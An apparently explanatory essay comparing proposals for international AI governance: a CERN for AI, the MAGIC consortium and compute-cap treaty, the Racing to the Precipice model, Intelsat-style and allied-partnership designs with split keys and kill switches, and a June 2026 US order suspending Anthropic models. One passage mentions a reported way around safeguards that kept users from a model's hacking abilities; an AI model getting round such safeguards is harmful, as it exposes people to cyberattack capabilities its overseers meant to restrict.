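CERN's founders had advantages that an AI project would lack. According to the CERN Courier, they were mostly Western Europeans who shared one scientific discipline, and they included respected Nobel laureates who had friends among diplomats. The Courier predicts that new global institutions will struggle with nationalism over technology and possible capture by multinational companies.

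Particle physics also had no large commercial market. A company could not sell the Higgs boson, the particle whose existence CERN confirmed, so member states gave up little by sharing the discovery. CERN did produce the World Wide Web, which had enormous commercial value, but it was an unexpected by-product, so member states had not spent years bargaining over who would own it. Members of a CERN for AI would expect valuable products and would bargain over ownership from the start.

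CERN's ban on military work was easier to accept for a similar reason. Nuclear physics had produced the atomic bomb, but the convention confined CERN's laboratories to high-energy particles, which had little direct military use by the time CERN grew. Governments that wanted weapons could build them elsewhere without losing anything because of the ban. They also made sure that no member has to share information if it thinks that would harm its security. By contrast, a general-purpose AI model that helps design a vaccine or write software may also help plan an attack, so a state that accepted the same ban would give up a real advantage.

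The duty to publish would cause even more trouble, because releasing a dangerous model's weights is much riskier than releasing a measurement. Brundage's plan therefore depends on keeping weights secret, and he suggests dividing knowledge of training methods so that one defector cannot reveal everything. His project would keep CERN's international membership and shared machines, but it would drop the publication rule and might relax the military one, the two rules that made CERN easiest for outsiders to trust.

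A science service like the one Koukoulopoulos proposes could follow CERN more closely by publishing its tests, data and results and refusing military customers. A safety institute could do the same for most of its work, though it would have to withhold a few findings, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards.

### CERN and its imitators on the four tests

*Towards the European strategy for particle physics* credits CERN with making Europe a world leader in experimental particle physics, with significant contributions from its smaller countries. Reaching the AI frontier would be harder. The International Centre for Future Generations put the cost of a world-class AI developer at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is far below AI companies' total spending, but it is a third of the budget of the EU's seven-year research programme. Europe would also face obstacles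 other than cost. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that training a model across several countries would ease electricity shortages and make political agreement easier, but would leave Europe just as short of chips.

Speed may be as serious a limit as money. CERN took almost five years to go from a speech to a treaty in force. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, the computing needed to match a given model would become more than 200 times cheaper over a negotiation that long. A plan that was ambitious when talks began could be obsolete by the time they ended.

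CERN's decision-making is fair to small states and gives scientists a formal place beside politicians. Citizens have a say only through their governments, and countries outside CERN have no say. An AI version would probably struggle to keep equal votes for member states. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity and seems unlikely to accept the same vote as Portugal on what to build with it. If votes were based on computing capacity instead, the United States would control a project that the other members were helping to pay for.

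CERN's terms of use are similar to the genome project's because everyone can read the results. A frontier AI project could not promise everyone access to every model, but its choices would at least be predictable if members agreed on a schedule of access in advance. Brundage's tiers are a reasonable starting point for that schedule.

CERN does best on durability. Its rules have lasted for seventy years and no single government can repeal them, whereas OpenAI could drop its ban on military uses by editing a web page. But no member has ever had much to gain from breaking CERN's rules. States can also leave a programme after giving notice. A state that leaves a collider project mostly loses access to a machine, but one that left an AI project could take home engineers who know how to build the next model.

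## The Multinational AGI Consortium: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments set up one international laboratory for advanced AI and make it illegal for anyone else to do the same work. Most proposals for a CERN for AI would instead add a laboratory to those that already exist.

States would create MAGIC by treaty and be its members. Companies could keep building specialised AI, such as software that reads medical scans, but they would lose the right to train the most powerful general models. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

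### How MAGIC would work

Many proposed rules for AI rely on testing a model once it is finished. Hausenloy and colleagues think this could be too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. They want people to be able to watch a training run and stop it, which is easier in one facility than in many competing ones.

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, using designs that people can understand and whose limits researchers can prove. If this worked, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

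Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence that these safer designs work, and they expect ordinary models to beat them in an open market. This is one reason for the ban, because a safer design that costs more or does less has time to improve only if nobody can legally sell the dangerous alternative.

The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for leaking secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing its atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

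MAGIC would need to protect some of its safety research. For example, if it found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models might get a far more powerful system. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

Any state could join MAGIC, which would choose its laboratory staff for expertise, after checks on security and conflicts of interest, and would try to balance nationalities. Membership would not guarantee jobs for a state's citizens, so a small country might promise never to build advanced AI and still have no citizens on the staff.

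In return, the consortium would share the benefits. The first would probably be scientific results from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Copying a result costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. Later, general systems might do much of the work that people are now paid to do, and members would divide the profits "equitably".

Hausenloy and colleagues do not define that word, and the definition could greatly change how much each member receives. If 100 members shared $100 billion equally, each would get $1 billion. If they shared it by population, a country with a fifth of the members' total population would get $20 billion.

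### The compute cap and its enforcement

A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to limit compute because chips are physical and hard to hide, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations for training one model. They cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that in 2023 probably about 30 organisations worldwide could gather enough chips for a leading model.

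Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, turned the idea into a draft treaty, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) credits to Miotti and Wasil together. It has three tiers:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²¹ | No limit under the treaty, though states may add their own |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | Developers must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits |
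| Above 10²⁴ | Ban on development, possession and use, civilian or military |

The treaty also bans AGI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they need.

If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, a thousand such chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days. A single chip would reach the lower limit in the same time, so the middle tier would cover many fairly small developers.

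Enforcement would have several parts:

- Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would refuse any training run above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues say that these companies already track the size of runs for their own purposes.
- Each state would report where its large collections of advanced chips are. Independent evaluators would check the reports and look for secret sites, under a procedure that the states have yet to negotiate.
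- Governments would practise stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, an updated version of a paper he wrote for a British summit in 2023, suggests a drill in which OpenAI switches off ChatGPT for a few minutes.
- Members would refuse to sell advanced chips, or the designs and equipment for making them, to states that stayed out or cheated. They could also impose sanctions.

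Cloud companies seem the weakest part of enforcing the ban. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power but also use it to develop their own AI, so they would be policing themselves. A secret military project would not rent its chips from them. The treaty therefore depends mostly on inspectors and control over the chip supply.

Better training methods would also weaken the cap. If they alone produced the tenfold fall in costs every two years that Ho and colleagues cite, the cap would have to fall to 10²² after four years to keep banning the same abilities. A developer could then break the rule in a month with ten chips, which are much easier to hide than a thousand. The treaty provides for a review at least once a year, but Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute limit may eventually stop working, so the cap is best understood as a way to gain some years for research.

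Miotti described the treaty's original cap of 10²⁴ calculations as around the size of ChatGPT, and companies have trained much larger models since. Because the treaty bans use as well as development, adopting that cap today would mean switching off products with a billion users. Governments would almost certainly have to set a higher cap or exempt existing models.

Under the draft treaty, an international agency would study powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Oddly, the treaty's main obligations don't exempt the agency's own training runs. *Taking control* includes that exemption and names MAGIC as the only body that could exceed the cap.

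### What the race model adds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a mathematical reason to prefer one laboratory. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

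A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, which measures how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to that team, because this is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when s = d/e, so the leader can afford that much safety, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the other team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

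| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to the other team of overtaking | Value to the other team of losing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The leader has the same technical advantage in every row, but the risk falls from 80% to nothing as the teams become less hostile.

Adding teams can also raise the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the model gives an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity among the five teams brings the risk down to about 67%. A single team has nobody to race, so it can choose full safety without falling behind, which is the argument for MAGIC's monopoly.

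Benefit sharing makes defeat less painful. If both sides were certain to split the gains equally whoever won, losing would be as good as winning and e would be 0. But they have to believe the promise to share. If each side sees only a 50% chance that the winner will share, the winner can expect three-quarters of the gains and the loser a quarter. Losing is then worth a third as much as winning, so e is about 0.67, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Some gains are also hard to split, and a rival's promise of new medicines will not do much to reassure a government that fears military domination.

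In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With two teams, capabilities spread as before and maximum enmity, the average risk is 50% if nobody knows and 67% if everybody does. Miotti's treaty would have states declare their chips and share evidence about dangerous abilities. This helps while the ban holds, because each side can see that the others are complying. If the ban collapsed, though, the race would restart with everyone knowing more about how close their rivals were, which raises the risk in the model.

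Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and list ways to refine it, such as varying the level of enmity between teams. It also leaves out inspectors, cheating and any way for research to make safety easier to achieve. For MAGIC, the biggest omission is what happens after one team has won the monopoly. The model assumes that a team choosing full safety causes no disaster, but MAGIC's founders admit that they don't yet know how to build a safe system. It also leaves out the danger that a single project might abuse its power. The model supports reducing competition, but its percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

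### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. It would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

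The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps because it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first. He also insisted on keeping the veto, since the United States and its friends would have had a majority in the new authority.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

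MAGIC's founders would avoid part of this problem by having the United States and a few other countries stop their own largest training runs before asking the rest of the world to join. This opening offer is more generous than Baruch's. But by the Korea Times figures, American companies could restart with about five times China's computing capacity if the United States and China both obeyed the cap and the treaty then collapsed. China could reasonably ask the United States to dismantle some data centres first, much as Gromyko asked it to destroy its bombs.

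Miotti's treaty also brings back the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. States would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each block action against themselves.

The Baruch Plan is the main inspiration for Rufo Guerreschi's public-private variant. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium that participating states would run democratically, alongside a ban on unsafe AI. Companies would contribute staff and intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the results. Private investors could hold non-voting shares. These terms at least give companies a reason to join, which MAGIC mostly does not.

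Funding is a problem, however. Guerreschi's laboratory would need at least $15 billion to start with, and that amount would grow five- to tenfold each year unless AI became much cheaper to build. At the lower rate, it would reach $375 billion after two years. The initiative claims that the Baruch Plan came close to succeeding. The vote was heavily in its favor, but the plan never had the support of the Soviet Union, the country it most needed.

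### Would governments and companies agree now?

The number of people in the industry who publicly support slowing AI development has grown quickly. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, many insiders back an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to lead in creating an international regulator to slow AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a law requiring developers to post details of their training runs in a public database. Outsiders could then raise the alarm, but by the race model's logic, competitors would also learn how far ahead or behind they were.

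In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised independent auditors permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within an hour and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. These are significant concessions, but each company would still own its laboratory and decide what to build, control that MAGIC would take away.

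Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. His condition suggests that some companies might accept a limit that applied to everyone. Only governments can impose such a limit, and setting it by law would also spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on one among themselves.

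The American government has rejected international regulation of AI, and a treaty that gave an international body the only advanced AI laboratory would be a very strong form of it. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and said that the only control it needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

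Washington and Beijing are at least talking about AI. They held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls this a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", a term officials use loosely. The Chinese version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to AI.

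Since then the agenda has become a little clearer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after their meeting.

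Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even for a warning channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

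Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, safety is lowest when the lead is small and enmity is high. The two governments would gain most from an agreement under those conditions, but the same conditions make one hard to reach.

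The channel is still worth having. Miotti's treaty includes a hotline, and officials who get used to reporting accidents to each other may later accept something stronger. But a shared laboratory and a ban on all the others would be a far larger commitment.

### From a joint laboratory to an outright ban

Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, now campaigns instead for a ban on superintelligence. He made his case in two articles in September 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act before another warning. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argued that the slower pace Amodei wanted would do nothing about the danger of extinction, because the companies would still reach superintelligence.

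He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. They would make agreements with other states one at a time, use deterrence, and check compliance through the West's control over chips. He says this "does not mean a global regulator". AI for defence, science and business could continue.

The article does not mention MAGIC, so Miotti has not formally abandoned it. But his new plan keeps the moratorium and leaves out the consortium, with no joint laboratory, shared benefits or international staff. This plan is easier to start, since a few countries could act without first agreeing on how to run a laboratory or divide its profits. But it offers less to countries outside the coalition, which would have to give up superintelligence in return for safety alone.

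The new ban covers less than the old one, which may help politically. A bill by the British MP Alex Sobel would ban "a system that could disempower state authorities", and more than 70 parliamentarians backed it within days of Jacob Coxon's warning, according to Miotti. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban in the United States. However, nobody can reliably tell before a training run whether the resulting system will be able to disempower a state. An inspector can count the planned calculations beforehand, so a workable law would probably need a compute limit as well.

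Whether a ban needs a consortium depends on how the ban is supposed to end. An October 2025 open letter, which Miotti cites in support, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports it. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. Marketing AI Institute reports that he thought such a ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work. He also disliked the idea of giving the technology to governments that already have armies and police.

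Ball has found a real problem with temporary bans. Researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems, as MAGIC would at first, but somebody would eventually have to build superintelligence, and governments would have to decide who. A permanent ban avoids that question. Anyone who wants superintelligence one day, but not yet, has to answer it, and MAGIC is one of the few proposals that tries to.

### A laboratory that depends on its ban

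Unusually, MAGIC would approach the capability test by stopping the companies rather than trying to catch up with them. It would start from roughly the level of 2023 and move forward only when it was safe. This could make it much cheaper than a laboratory that has to outspend Amazon. But if a large company or country ignored the ban, MAGIC would be too slow to matter.

MAGIC's decision rights are mostly unspecified. Miotti promises "democratic oversight", but neither he nor his co-authors say how many votes each member would have or who would decide whether a system is safe, which would be MAGIC's most important decision. A cautious member might never accept the evidence of safety, while one that expected large profits might accept it too soon. CERN's founders wrote their voting rules into its convention, and MAGIC's founders would need to do the same.

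The terms of use are generous for scientific results but vague for everything else. For the most powerful systems, the founders would have to replace "equitably" with a formula before anyone knew how large the profits would be, because countries are more likely to agree on a fair rule while they are unsure who will benefit from it.

Durability looks like MAGIC's weakest point. Its rules would last only as long as the ban, and cheaper training would make the ban harder to enforce every year. A state could also gain a lead by leaving, because the remaining members would have promised not to race. The threat of losing access to chips might deter a small country, but it would be much less effective against the United States, which already has most of them. As host, Singapore could do little if a great power decided to take the laboratory's work.

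## A project led by the United States and its allies, on the model of Intelsat

An international AI laboratory would struggle without the United States and its chips, but it would also have trouble holding the country to the rules once it had joined. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests giving the United States most of the votes and its allies enough to influence decisions. Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first global satellite network, divided votes this way in the 1960s.

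### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned its own satellite network. Most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union won them over, and needed a quick success in space.

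In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company with a legal mandate to build a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies held half of its shares and the general public the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964. Members put in capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Companies from each member country won work in proportion to that country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

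Each Intelsat member's votes depended on its use of the system, first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as the budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States and those three allies could pass the decision without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

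European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. They negotiated as a bloc instead and got a promise that members would agree on permanent terms later. Talks on those terms ran from 1969 to 1971, and the terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and took management away from Comsat by 1979. They also created an assembly with one vote per country and a procedure for approving separate regional networks.

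Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business and forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Its rules forbade charging different customers different prices, so poor countries got the cuts too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting this arrangement, especially after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

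This history is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might refuse to do the same. Armed forces also had their own satellites, so Intelsat never had to control military ones. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes.

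### Forethought's design for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this precedent, for a project that would build AGI and then superintelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticise.

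Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, since its presence might keep China out. Taiwan and China could buy shares later, as could other countries and large companies.

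The shares would be divided like this:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The eight other founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries that obey the project's limits would receive 10%, half of it in equal parts and half by population.
- Later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies that bought shares would get profits but no votes.

Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit MAGIC's founders suggested. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models.

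Hiring the leading companies would avoid the years needed to build a new laboratory. But the contractor's staff would know how everything works, and they could override the governments' legal control by threatening to leave. In 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, then agreed to reinstate him after most of the staff threatened to quit. The nine governments would therefore need a second company able to take over.

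The project would also need a great deal of money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If other countries get their 10% share for free and everyone else pays in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $578 billion for such a run. The eight other founders would owe about $167 billion, or $21 billion each on average, and later investors would owe the remaining $256 billion.

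### Which votes the United States could win or block alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the contractor, setting the basic values a model is trained to follow, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

The power this gives the United States depends on who buys the 23%, because shares held by companies carry no votes. The table counts the 10% reserved for other countries as voting shares. If they aren't, the American share of the votes is higher still.

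| | Countries buy all of the 23% | Companies buy all of the 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of the votes | 52% | 67.5% |
| Can the US win an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the US reach two-thirds of the votes alone? | No, it needs another 14.7 points | Yes |
| Can the US block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Other founders the US needs for a major decision | At least five of eight | At least five of eight |

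If countries buy the 23%, the United States and the other eight founders will together have 67% of the votes, barely above two-thirds. If the eight had equal stakes and one of them voted against the others, the rest would have about 65% and would need votes from outside the group to reach two-thirds.

If companies buy nearly all of the 23%, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the requirement that the founders separately approve major decisions stops it from making them alone. The plain-English treaty at the end of the proposal omits that requirement, probably by mistake, which would let the United States make every major decision alone. Governments could prevent this by counting companies' shares in the total or by capping the American vote, as Intelsat's members did in 1973.

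Enforcement is also a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions. The safety policy for such runs would need two-thirds of the votes, but the United States could decide alone on anything that policy left open.

### Split keys and kill switches

The design adds physical and technical controls to voting. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them.

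Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with fuller notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. In a version that requires two people, the secret is a number on the vertical axis of a graph, with a slanting line drawn through it. Each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two people can join their points and see where the line crosses the axis, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine.

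This could give the allies more power than their 15% of the votes would. Any four of them could refuse to unlock the weights, even after the United States had won the vote on an ordinary decision. But a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, and whoever controls the building might copy the weights then. Chips would have to protect the weights from copying during use, and the allies would have to trust those chips.

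Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept a switch under foreign control. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the project's chips and could destroy only its own chips. The United States would probably find this easier to accept because its chips would keep running.

### Who gets the profits

Suppose the project made $100 billion in a year. The United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 for each American. If 150 countries with 6 billion people qualified for the reserved 10%, a country of 60 million would receive about $83 million, or $1.40 a person.

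Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models, a right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That promise may be worth more to them than the money. Countries that trained forbidden models or attacked members would lose all these benefits and be unable to trade in anything related to AI.

The formula is at least specific, unlike MAGIC's promise to share "equitably". Forethought concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people, but doubts that the United States would agree to anything much fairer.

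### A partnership without votes for the allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership that would require even less of the United States. He thinks voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so the US government would make the decisions after consulting its allies and the companies, which could object or leave.

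Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several countries. Allied governments that pay more get more of the technology and earlier delivery. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation. Other frontier projects would eventually join because chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. This is the proposal's preferred alternative to banning private training runs, though the effect may be similar for a company that can't buy the chips.

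| | Forethought | Allied partnership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allies' influence | Votes, plus joint approval of major decisions | Consultation and the right to leave |
| Data centres | Half in the United States | In the United States |
| Limit on other frontier projects | Agreed ban above 10²⁷ calculations | Priority access to chips |
| Taiwan | May invest, but not as a founder | Partner |
| China | May invest | Excluded |

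Belfield ranks the partnership against a project run by companies and one run by a single state. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He presents these rankings as his own judgments. A partnership in which one government decides everything seems unlikely to resist misuse much better than that government alone. Belfield answers that unhappy allies could withdraw their money, chips and staff. This would work best early on, while the project still needed them.

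### Checks inside the laboratory

Neither proposal explains in much detail who could stop a dangerous experiment on an ordinary working day. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, does. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise the work, but suggests what institutions it would need:

- Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid a training run or the internal use of a new model.
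- Before each main stage of a model's development, staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run for a short time. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board.
- Internal auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the danger didn't also get to say how large it was.
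- Staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. An allied project could instead let each founder nominate a member.

A board like this could make accidents less likely, but it would do less to prevent deliberate abuse, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety and leaves decisions about strategic uses to others. If a president wanted to use a perfectly reliable model against political opponents, the board would have no technical reason to object.

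### Is one project safer than several?

A coalition with most of the world's chips and the best companies could pause development for several months and still be ahead, which would reduce the risk of disaster if the race model is right. It could also apply one set of safety limits without worrying that a less careful American company would undercut them. Elected governments have a better claim than shareholders to decide how much risk the public should bear, and that claim is stronger when several governments decide together.

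Forethought also argues that a coalition would reduce the risk of dictatorship. Each country has reason to fear the others, so it will demand checks on them. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and a majority of a coalition's leaders is much less likely to want this than any single leader is. Suppose each of nine leaders had a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the project. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least six would be willing is about 1 in 16,000. Real leaders influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. More importantly, the calculation assumes that one country can't seize the system without the others' keys.

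A coup is the most serious danger of centralisation. Someone who took over one AI company today and tried to use its models to seize power would face rivals with similarly capable models, but someone who captured a single project would not. Guards and secrecy rules meant to stop foreign spies could also hide a plot from legislators and the press.

Belfield replies that rising costs have already limited frontier AI to a few companies, so the change might be from about four projects to one. But the move to a single project matters most, because it removes every remaining rival. Forethought's treaty would at least forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. This rule is sensible if inspectors from several countries can check the training.

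Secrecy can also lead honest officials into bad decisions. The Manhattan Project's funding was hidden from the vice president, the Cabinet and Congress. During the Cold War, secrecy contributed to mistaken American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged the arms race. An allied project would have to justify its budget to several parliaments, so outsiders would probably learn more about it than about a purely American one. They might still learn less about it than about companies that publish test results and compete for customers.

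A coalition that controlled the best chips and shut uncooperative countries out of AI trade would give China a strong reason to speed up its own work, steal the coalition's model weights or sabotage its data centres. Belfield argues that China would have less to fear from a joint project than from an American one, since it would be hard to persuade several allies to support a surprise attack in secret. The partners could also share some test results with China to show what they were building.

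This might reassure China a little. But under Belfield's plan the United States could overrule every ally, and under Forethought's plan China could buy at most 23% of a project in which the Americans hold 52%. A limit that applied equally to both countries would probably reassure China more.

The researcher who proposed Forethought's design has also become less sure that it is a good idea. He says in Forethought's notes that AI research may speed up less suddenly than he had thought as AI does more of it, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people want. If so, the world would gain less from a project able to pause, but putting so much power in one place would still be dangerous. The case for a single project therefore depends on how sudden and dangerous the arrival of superintelligence looks, and is stronger the more it looks like both.

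### June 2026: the United States switches off a model

Both designs would put much or all of the project in the United States. The US government's actions in June 2026 showed what a host state can do to an AI model's foreign users.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older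 models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials had told the company they knew of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and that other companies' models could do similar things. Some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Others pointed out that Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general release.

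The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had first agreed to security commitments.

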